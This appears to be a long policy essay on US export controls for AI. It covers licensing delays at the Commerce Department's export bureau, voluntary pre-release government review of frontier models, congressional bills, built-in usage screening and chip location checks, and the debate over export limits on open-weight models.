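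BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, approving 85 per cent of them and taking 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared the two averages in a July 2026 letter and blamed the bureau's current leaders for the slowdown. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office.

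Exporters describe longer waits than the official average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56 per cent of firms waited more than 180 days on average, and only 22 per cent got answers within the legal limit. The firms also reported especially long delays for deemed exports. Only 31 firms took part, mostly large chip companies that trade associations had contacted, and firms with complaints were probably more willing to reply. Both sets of figures could still be right, because the bureau's average covers only applications it has finished processing. An application that has been pending for a year does not affect the average until the bureau finishes with it.

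Staff numbers are harder to pin down. Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about a fifth of its employees, and asked how many had left BIS. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions heavy turnover at the bureau. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its work on China and Russia had grown a lot. Officials told the auditors that unstable budgets discouraged them from planning beyond the next year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). In April, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* to speed up licensing.

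If a popular model had a million foreign business customers and each needed a licence, BIS would need about 33 years to process the applications at its 2025 pace. Officials could judge the models themselves much more easily, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the Commerce Department, has already carried out more than 40 evaluations.

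### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump formalized model-by-model review in Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be some time before the public one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period in an earlier draft was 90 days.

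All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more oversight without formal licensing. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order. BIS kept the powers it already had under the 2018 Act, and Commerce used them against Anthropic, which had shown the government its model before release. The law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary a review can be when officials can impose export controls on a company at the last minute, whether or not it takes part.

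Officials spent the next two months working out the details. On 4 August they reviewed a draft with several large developers at the White House, as Forlini reported in *Baffling* (2026). The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models they cover or the trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using tests that may be classified. Keeping the tests secret has a purpose, because publishing questions about cyberattacks would help developers train for the test and show attackers what worries the government. It is harder to see why the names of the trusted partners, or the procedure for becoming one, should be secret.

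In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first full meeting. Michael, one of its vice chairs, is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI companies and for how they report incidents.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early example of informal review. In late June, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI reportedly agreed. Foreign and American customers outside the group had to wait, but nobody who was already using the model lost access, so the intervention was much gentler than the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It also left very little for a court to review, because OpenAI had agreed to a request.

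OpenAI had proposed a broadly similar arrangement to the White House in March 2025. Under a voluntary partnership, developers would share models and knowledge with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws in return. Anthropic wants the government to have firmer powers. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter calling for regulation that could block unsafe releases of powerful models. Shortly afterwards, an Anthropic model became subject to an order that was not based on any such regulation.

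Michael is suspicious of companies that ask the government to stop them, and suggests that they want to keep rivals from getting ahead. He agreed with interviewers from *The Information* that export controls are an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he sees them as one of several ways to deal with AI companies that do not cooperate, alongside enforcement by the Justice Department. That is reasonable when cooperation means fixing a dangerous flaw, since a developer's refusal to fix one makes its model more dangerous to export. But a company can also be uncooperative by refusing a military contract or criticising a minister, and neither affects whether a foreign customer should have its model.

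### Favouritism, and Rasser's reply

The main worry about case-by-case review is that, without published standards, outsiders cannot tell a security judgement from a grudge. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media before the June order. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but Commerce published no findings that could rule it out.

Ordinary licensing has a similar problem, even with its deadlines and committees. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood, which small firms can seldom afford. Policy also changes with elections. BIS says that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences to companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Whichever policy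 was wiser, exporters could not have foreseen the difference by reading the law, which was the same under both administrations.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser accepts most of this but still wants case-by-case decisions. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. He proposes that Congress turn CAISI into an independent agency that reviews every frontier model for 30 days before release. Each review would produce written findings, and outside experts would check the results. For an urgent threat, the agency could complete a first review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within the next 30 days.

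The remedy would depend on what the reviewers found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch, and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, referral to other departments |

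Rasser expects critics to say that industry would capture such an agency. He replies that the existing system is already captured, because the June order began with a private report to the Treasury Secretary from the chief executive of Amazon, itself an AI developer. His agency would have leaders with fixed, staggered terms, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of fees. He claims its risk of capture would be "strictly less" than today's. These safeguards would help, but "strictly" is too strong. An ad hoc order affects one company now and then, while a compulsory review would affect every frontier release, so anyone who gained influence over the agency would have many more chances to use it.

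The 72-hour timeline looks more realistic than it sounds, because Rasser does not expect anyone to test a whole model in that time. The agency would already have results from the review before release, and would only have to check whether one reported exploit works. That still requires staff. CAISI has about 30 and has received some $30 million in total since 2024, while Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

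BIS's record gives some reason to doubt the deadlines, since the 90-day limit on licences is also law and exporters say the bureau often misses it. When a licence decision is late, the exporter cannot ship. Under Rasser's plan, a late decision would instead end the restriction. This would give officials a strong reason to be on time, but a dangerous model could return to the market because the agency was short of staff.

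### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed giving the government some of these powers by statute, but none of the proposals had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

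The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act differ in when officials step in. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This is close to an export licence, except that American customers would also have to wait for it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, who could learn about a capability while the developer was still working on it. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

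A developer would probably find the MONITOR Act easier to plan around because the developer could anticipate the decision. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would know more when they decided, and would not have to rely on what the company chose to put in an application. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and until then officials who wanted to stop a release would still have to rely on the powers Commerce used in June.

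## The case for automated screening

A licensing officer has to rely largely on what a buyer promises to do with an export, and a compute threshold applies regardless of who the buyer is. Supporters of automated screening want software to check what users do after the export and block any attempt at a forbidden use.

Microsoft and OpenAI proposed such a system to the US government on 9 November 2020, the last day of BIS's consultation on foundational technologies. Microsoft described the joint submission in a blog post the next day. VentureBeat identified the post's author as Sarah O'Hare O'Neal, a Microsoft lawyer responsible for global trade.

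O'Neal argues that performance criteria cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Her main example is facial recognition software, which can help the police find a missing child or help a government find a dissident. A rule against exporting very accurate systems would block both uses. She adds that technical limits quickly go out of date and cut American companies off from customers and talent, even in allied countries. Foreign suppliers then fill the gap, including some that may be hostile to the United States.

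The chip industry made much the same case in the same consultation. Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) pointed out that surveillance equipment usually contains the same technology as harmless commercial products. It cited satellites as a warning about foreign competition. In the late 1990s Congress put all commercial satellite technology, sensitive or not, under the same strict controls as weapons. Companies in allied countries then developed competing products they could sell with far fewer restrictions, and American manufacturers lost much of their market share.

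The satellite example supports the argument only for technology that foreign companies can match. If no foreign company can build an equivalent model, an export control still reduces the American developer's sales, but its customers have no equally good supplier.

The developers had made similar objections in the 2018–19 consultation on emerging technologies, which drew more than 230 comments, according to the US-China Business Council's *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*. O'Neal cites the comments that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each filed then on the drawbacks of relying on traditional controls alone. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy head at the time, told the New York Times that the government could sensibly control very few AI exports, in an article archived by News Sniffer as *Curbs on A.I. Exports?*. The Internet Association, a trade body whose members included Google, warned in its *Comments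 on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that small firms would be the least able to cope with overbroad rules. IBM asked BIS to concentrate on specific, non-commercial applications, according to Schwarber's *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (2019).

Most of this advice concerned what BIS should not control. By 2020 the chip industry and O'Neal agreed that BIS should instead restrict particular users and uses. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought BIS could do this with powers it already had, such as the Entity List and "is informed" letters, if it had more staff. But O'Neal saw that exporters often cannot find out who is using their product or what for, so she proposed building the check into the product itself.

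### How the system would work

The government would decide who may use a sensitive technology and for what purposes. Companies would build those rules into the technology, which would apply them continuously, not only when a customer first gets access. O'Neal describes four kinds of tool.

Software features would verify the user's identity and control the flow of information, for instance by tracking what data goes into the product and where the results go. The software would check whether these facts match those expected for an authorised user. A "tag" would extend the same controls to derivatives, so if a customer adapted a face-matching model to a new population, the adapted model would keep the original's restrictions. This works as long as the derivative runs on software that reads the tag. But a customer could record the model's answers and train a new model on them, and that derivative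 would have no tag.

"Hardware roots of trust" would do a similar job in the equipment. A root of trust is a component, usually holding a secret key installed at the factory, that lets the machine check that its software is genuine. Under the proposal, only authorised code or data could pass through the equipment. O'Neal compares this to the security chips that protect payments on mobile phones and prevent cheating on games consoles. Phone makers install such chips in enormous numbers, so they need not be expensive. Hobbyists have broken the protection on several consoles, however, which makes them a less reassuring precedent.

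Tamper-resistant tools would stop users from removing the other controls. O'Neal gives no design, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one from later research, though nobody has yet built a working prototype. An extra processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

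Finally, AI would help identify forbidden users and uses, and would improve as the government changed its policy and as people attempted misuse. O'Neal's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which completed text that a user typed in. This was a good guess, since developers now use AI models as safety classifiers, including the ones Anthropic built around Fable 5.

### A search for a missing child

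Suppose a charity in Nairobi buys a face-matching system from an American company and keeps the server in its own office. With all four tools in place, the system might work like this:

1. BIS writes the policy. Charities may use the system to search for missing people, and nobody may use it to identify people at political gatherings.
2. A case worker logs in. The software verifies her identity, confirms that she works for the charity, and checks both names against the control lists.
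3. The root of trust in the server confirms that nobody has altered the software, and obtains authorisation to run it.
4. She uploads a photograph of a missing boy and searches pictures from hospitals and shelters. One child's face and those collections fit the permitted purpose, so she gets her results.
5. A colleague trains a copy of the model on more East African faces to make it more accurate. The copy carries the original's tag, and the same restrictions apply to it.
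6. A month later, somebody uses her account to upload 400 faces cut from photographs of a street protest, and asks for names. The screening software blocks the search and records the attempt, which the company uses to improve its detection.
7. The intruder tries to replace the software on the server with a version that has no checks. The root of trust detects the change, and the server does not start.

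A rule based on accuracy would have given the same answer to the case worker and the intruder. A licensing officer would probably have approved the charity and never heard about the protest.

The system is weakest at step 6. If a ferry sinks near Mombasa, the case worker might well upload 400 faces from a photograph of the crowd on board. The software would need information about the ferry to distinguish her from the intruder, or she would need a quick way to explain the upload to a person.

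### What the proposal left open

O'Neal's post gives no estimate of how many forbidden uses the software would miss or how many legitimate ones it would block, and it sets no standard that a product would have to meet before BIS relied on it. The post also includes no plan for independent audits, although each company would be enforcing government policy with software it wrote and could change at any time.

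The post also does not provide for appeals. A company that BIS refuses a licence gets written reasons, whereas the case worker in Nairobi might see only an error message. Companies could fix this fairly cheaply by having staff review disputed refusals, though they would need people who understand export policy and are available during working hours in Nairobi.

It is harder to decide who should be liable if the screening software lets a weapons laboratory through. BIS could hold the exporter responsible, as it can for any other honest mistake, but cautious companies would then set their software to block anything doubtful. If BIS instead excused every company that had installed approved software, companies would have little reason to look for the software's failures. The post doesn't recommend either approach.

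The system would also have to inspect what users do. Information-flow controls on a medical model might require access to patients' scans, and the learning component needs records of suspicious requests. The post doesn't specify who would store these records, for how long, or whether the US government could read them. A hospital in Munich might prefer a slightly worse model from a supplier that doesn't send reports to the US government. Foreign companies could then fill the gap, as O'Neal warned.

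The government would also have to write its policy in terms that software can apply. No database has a category for "oppressed dissident", and a government looking for a dissident may well have listed him as a terrorist.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the idea. It had invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI and had recently agreed to license GPT-3 exclusively, as VentureBeat noted. Built-in checks suit companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access much better than they suit developers who give their models away.

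### Microsoft's narrower request in 2024

In October 2023 BIS asked whether it should restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through cloud services. Microsoft's reply was much less ambitious than the 2020 proposal. It asked BIS to bar specific "entities of concern", such as companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List, and to avoid bans on whole countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). It also suggested replacing export controls on cloud providers with "know-your-customer" rules, like those that require banks to verify who their clients are. In the same submission Microsoft recommended compulsory cybersecurity standards for companies that provide computing infrastructure for AI (Weber, 2024, *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip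 providers*).

These measures establish who the customer is and protect the data centre. They don't detect what the customer is doing, and that detection was the main attraction of the 2020 system. But a cloud provider can introduce them without new hardware and can check a customer's identity without reading their data.

Other commenters disagreed about whether BIS needed cloud controls at all. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted limited controls soon on Chinese military and intelligence users and on extremely large training runs, so that officials could gain experience before they needed stricter rules. CSET thought too few Chinese organisations were trying to rent controlled chips to make controls worthwhile. Its *Response to October 17 2023 AC/S IFR Request for Public Comment* added that BIS had several aims for cloud services and that each needed its own approach.

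Companies also complained about a test that BIS had already adopted for chip sales, which depends on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. Lenovo said that more and more multinationals have headquarters in two or more countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that a company can move its headquarters without notice, and the US-China Business Council asked for an official, regularly updated list of affected companies to screen against. Software could search such a list quickly, but someone would have to compile it first. The problem has become more pressing since November 2026, when BIS began applying a headquarters test to customers who rent computing power.

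Cloud providers already have much of the other information they would need. Ansari rates their billing records, which show the chips each customer uses and for how long, as ready for use in monitoring. BIS's November limit of 12 million units of processing performance corresponds to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a provider can easily see when one customer rents that many. But it can't see what that customer rents elsewhere, so a customer can avoid notice by dividing its work among several providers.

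### Chips that prove where they are

Hardware has developed more slowly than O'Neal's post suggested it might. Ansari assesses 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the ratings for those closest to the 2020 proposal:

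| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider suspends or limits a customer's access | Currently deployable |
| A cloud provider verifies its customers' identity and purpose | Near-term |
| A chip proves its location by answering signals | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| A chip needs a renewable digital licence to keep working | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
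| A chip counts the operations it performs | Requires R&D |
| A chip switches itself off when its licence expires | Requires R&D |
| Several governments must approve a training run before it starts | Speculative |

Nvidia's H100 already has a root of trust. The chip holds cryptographic keys installed at the factory, checks at start-up that its software is genuine, and can report the result to another computer. Cloud companies use these features to protect each customer's data from other customers. Ansari considers them much less reliable against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and plenty of time to attack it.

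Location checks are the most advanced of the new mechanisms. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip sold to a data centre in southern Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres from the server. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow response proves little because the network may be busy, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. To fake one, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a device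 near the server. According to research cited by Ansari, setting up and running several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but the server then gets no response, so investigators know which chips to ask about. This would greatly help BIS, which otherwise has to visit data centres to find missing chips, though BIS would also have to follow up on every chip that was merely broken or in storage.

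### Better terms for safer chips

Some researchers want BIS to reward companies for building in such features. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed changing the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. He would have cut the yearly limit from about 1,700 H100 chips per company to 200 for less trusted destinations and suspected smuggling routes, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. Chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS would have kept the higher limit.

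To get the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that it could regularly verify the chip's location, or that the chip would become much less useful if somebody moved or misused it. Removing the feature would also have to be expensive or leave evidence. BIS could withdraw the certificate if the protection failed. Burga would not have let certified chips go to China or Russia, because a determined state could probably defeat the protection.

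This is a fixed boundary that a company can cross by improving its product. Burga's precedent is a 2016 rule that lets companies send some controlled data abroad without a licence if they encrypt it well enough. Cloud providers now advertise that they meet the standard.

The lower limit by itself would have done less to stop smuggling than the certificate. To collect 17,000 chips, worth about $425 million at Burga's prices, a smuggler would have needed 10 front companies under the old limit and 85 under the new one. Burga estimates that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars, so the extra 75 would barely have reduced the profit. The extra companies would have given investigators more chances to notice a pattern, whereas location checks would have shown where the chips went.

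Burga's draft amendment to the Diffusion Rule became moot when the Trump administration dropped the rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a replacement should keep some version of the country tiers, which could have accommodated his idea. Congress considered location checks separately.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from that July, accepts several kinds of mechanism, including regular inspections at the buyer's premises and location checks by signal. A US-headquartered company could also certify that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps them under its own secure control. That option involves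 no new technology and would suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the committee's text. It calls for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler can prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive with little warning. It also gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman says she has no legal training, but both points are clear from the passages she quotes.

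Critics are more worried about the mechanisms themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen in. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is stronger for chips that officials can switch off remotely than for chips that answer a signal to show roughly where they are, because a remote off switch is a tempting target for hostile intelligence services.

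Supporters reply that the bill leaves out such switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as a requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a company could still add one voluntarily.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

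On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, also reports that the company will apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide. Nvidia is imposing a form of automated monitoring on foreign customers while Congress is still deciding whether to require one. The requirement is a private condition of business, so its enforcement depends on Nvidia's willingness to cut off customers who break it.

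### Software for exporters and officials

Much export-control paperwork is already done with software, although most of that software is simpler than what O'Neal had in mind. Exporters apply for licences on a BIS website. The government combines the restricted-party lists of several departments in a Consolidated Screening List, which a company's software can search automatically, allowing for different spellings of a name. Several firms sell programs that suggest a control-list number from a product's description, but the exporter is still responsible if the suggestion is wrong.

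Software updates can lag behind policy changes. BIS's October 2023 rules added ".z" to the classification numbers of certain chips. Customs brokers then had to ask for a way to enter the new code in the Automated Export System, the government database where exporters report shipments, and Intel complained that delays in updating the system made it harder to comply. O'Neal expected digital controls to adapt to new policies faster than traditional ones, but they can do so only if someone has the budget to update them.

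Officials could also use software to look for smuggling. According to Ansari, analysts can already search customs data for countries through which chips are diverted. If a small country's imports of processors rise sharply and its exports to China rise soon afterwards, BIS has a reason to send someone to look. The data would not show which importer was responsible.

### Access for verified users

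Companies have taken vetted access further than any other part of the 2020 proposal. Under this approach, a developer offers a powerful product only to users it has checked, or places fewer restrictions on them than on everyone else. O'Neal's post already described how Microsoft had limited access to Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic copy of a person's voice, according to who wanted it and why. A patient losing the ability to speak can use it to preserve her voice, but a fraudster could use it to imitate someone else's.

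Developers of frontier models now do something similar. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models in their own software. That September, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China and other unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified users do security work that its safeguards might otherwise block. Two months later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software.

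These programmes help when an engineer and a saboteur send identical requests. If the developer has confirmed that the engineer works for a water company, it can answer her and refuse the saboteur. But vetting can't reveal what somebody intends, and a criminal can steal or buy a verified account. Vetting also favours well-known institutions. A water company in Lagos may need the model as much as one in London, but have more trouble convincing an American developer that it is genuine.

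Under O'Neal's plan, the government would decide who could use a technology and for what, and companies would enforce its decisions. But in these programmes the developers mostly write the criteria themselves, so a foreign customer can pass every check and still be barred by an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

Automated screening does not work for open-weight models, since users can remove any checks. When Microsoft proposed know-your-customer rules for powerful AI in 2023, Fortune (2023) observed that open-source developers were unlikely to be able to comply, because anyone can download their models and use them for almost anything. A year later, Microsoft asked the government to define "open source" and "widely available" models in line with the existing export exemption for published technology, so that developers could keep distributing them freely, according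 to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). Under Microsoft's two positions, a customer would have to prove its identity to use a powerful hosted model but could download an equally powerful open one without doing so.

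## The case against export limits on models

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, change it and send it abroad without asking the developer. Some researchers and companies conclude that governments should not limit exports of released models at all. Some of them think a limit on published weights cannot work. Others want governments to judge whether a model is safe for anyone to have, whatever their nationality. Still others would keep export controls but apply them to chips, cloud services or unpublished know-how.

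### What counts as published

American export law already exempts most published model weights. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, defines unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes books in a public library and files on a public website. The text doesn't mention AI, but the definition easily fits weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models.

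The exclusion depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. Suppose BIS has sent an American company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence to send a model's weights abroad. The company would then need a licence to give a copy to a bank in Jakarta. But if it posted the weights on a public website, they would seem to fall outside the regulations, and the bank could download them. BIS might argue that the posting was itself an unlicensed export, although the definition doesn't depend on whether the developer needed a licence beforehand.

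A partial release does not count as publication, so a developer gets no such benefit if it gives its weights only to approved researchers or forbids recipients to share them. The rules are looser for unpublished scientific papers. A researcher in Pittsburgh can send a manuscript about a new training algorithm to a journal's reviewer in Beijing, provided she intends the manuscript to be made public if the journal accepts it.

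BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software unless the source code meets further conditions. It also controls files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models.

Requiring a licence to export model weights might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled against the licensing of encryption source code on that ground, though the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing. Weights are a harder case because, unlike source code, they aren't written by people and hardly anyone can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to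 include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts have usually required systems that license speech to set a short deadline for decisions and provide quick access to a judge, and an appeal to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security offers neither.

How multilateral export standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control.

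### Once the weights are out

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can get past the built-in safeguards with further training or a jailbreak. A rule against exporting such a model therefore restricts only people who choose to comply.

In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban all exports of AI models, including open ones, to China. Suppose Congress had passed it and a developer in Texas had complied by blocking downloads from Chinese internet addresses. A student in Singapore could still download the weights and post them on another site, where a laboratory in Shenzhen could find them the same evening.

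Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that controlled models would still leak through intermediaries and theft. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Smugglers also evade chip controls, but they have to move every chip, while one copy of a model can supply a whole country.

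This argument is strong for weights that are already public but much weaker for weights that are not, because developers have more reason to be careful before a release that nobody can undo. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel themselves look for a path between fully open and fully closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for exempting open weights, because the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls.

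### Judging the model instead of the customer

The Just Security article proposes that developers assess each model's risks before release, under independent oversight. They would look at marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to what people can already do, which depends on what similar models exist and who might misuse this one. The Chinese government may already have strong closed models and gain little from another open one, while a small terrorist group could gain a great deal. A ban on exports to China might therefore target the user who would gain least from the model.

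Under this proposal, most models would stay freely available. A model that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers, wherever they live. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) would apply the same principle to imports by requiring Chinese models to undergo the same safety tests as any others. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects bans on open models, but argues that their everyday use carries foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce to an acceptable level.

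These writers oppose export limits but accept some other limits on models. Their approach to the most dangerous models is stricter than an export control, because most Americans would lose access too.

One practical problem with assessing an open model is that the assessors have to predict what strangers will do to it later, including training it further on data the developer never saw. A second problem arises if the weights are released only to vetted researchers. That is not publication, so the Export Administration Regulations would apply to the weights. Now that weights are off the control list, a researcher in Lyon might not need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could require one by letter, and the user's nationality would then matter again.

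An American testing requirement would also have limited reach over foreign developers. It could bind a Chicago company that sells a service built on a Chinese model, but it could hardly stop a hacker in Chicago from downloading the same model from a Chinese website.

### Controls at other points

Khawam argues that export controls can still work against open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many users or producers have to pass through and that a government can control. He thinks a rule aimed at the published file comes too late, and that officials should look for a stage where somebody still has control.

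There are several candidates. A developer needs chips and know-how to train a model before publishing it, and users need chips of their own or a cloud service to run it. Opponents of limits on models disagree about which of these stages matter:

- **Chipmaking equipment.** Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) maintains that controls here still impose real costs and delays on China, though they can no longer decide which country leads in AI.
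- **Chips.** Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls have probably limited Chinese companies' computing power. But developers such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient.
- **Services.** International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* regards chip controls as overrated in the long run and points instead to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the same organisation's blog, also wants policymakers to pay more attention to firms that provide access to models.

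Control over services is more useful for big models than for small ones. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 25 of them just to hold the model. Few criminals own that many, and a cloud provider can check who is renting them. But such checks don't stop someone who runs a small model on a laptop, or a hostile government that has its own data centres.

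Export controls can still limit the spread of a developer's know-how after it publishes a model's weights. A competitor can use the weights to run and adapt the model, but can't learn from them how the developer prepared the training data or which experiments failed.

### Open abroad, regulated at home

The broadest alternative comes from *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), by Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community. They want the United States to keep its models open to the world, regulate them at home, cooperate with other countries on shared risks, and build a social safety net before AI displaces workers.

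Graylin and Rosenwasser reject two assumptions behind American policy. One is that the United States can keep most of the economic gains from AI by denying its best models to rivals. They reply that a government can lock up enriched uranium without much consequence, but not a commercial model, because foreign businesses build their own products on it and will look for another supplier if Washington cuts them off overnight. Export lists also can't affect the industries where China leads, such as batteries and industrial robots, or rare earths, where it does about 90 per cent of the world's refining.

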